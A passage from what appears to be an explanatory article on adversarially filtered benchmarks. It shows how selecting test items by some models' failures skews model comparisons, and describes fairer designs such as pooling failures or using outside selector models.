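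Running A again on the selected items corrects only part of this. A will often succeed on items it first failed by chance, so its score will rise. But it will fail again on items that expose a lasting weakness, and the test still lacks items that would expose B's equally serious weaknesses.

Two designs avoid the problem. The test maker can pool the failures of all the models in the comparison. In the example, the pool has 160 items, and A and B both score 37.5% on it. Or the test maker can select items using models that aren't in the comparison, though a model related to one of the selectors may still be at a disadvantage. *Humanity's First Exam* used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that expose a weakness typical of Google's or Anthropic's models had more chances to be selected than questions that expose one typical of OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2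 Astra has the highest score, at 92.4%. With such a mild filter the effect is probably small, but the published scores alone can't rule it out.

Even when rewrites are selected fairly, a model's score on them doesn't show how well it reads. Both models answered 90% of the full set of rewrites correctly, so a score of 37.5% on a pool of failures makes them look worse than they are. A developer can reasonably use one model's failures alone to find and fix its weaknesses, but measuring how well a model reads requires its score on the rewrites before selection.
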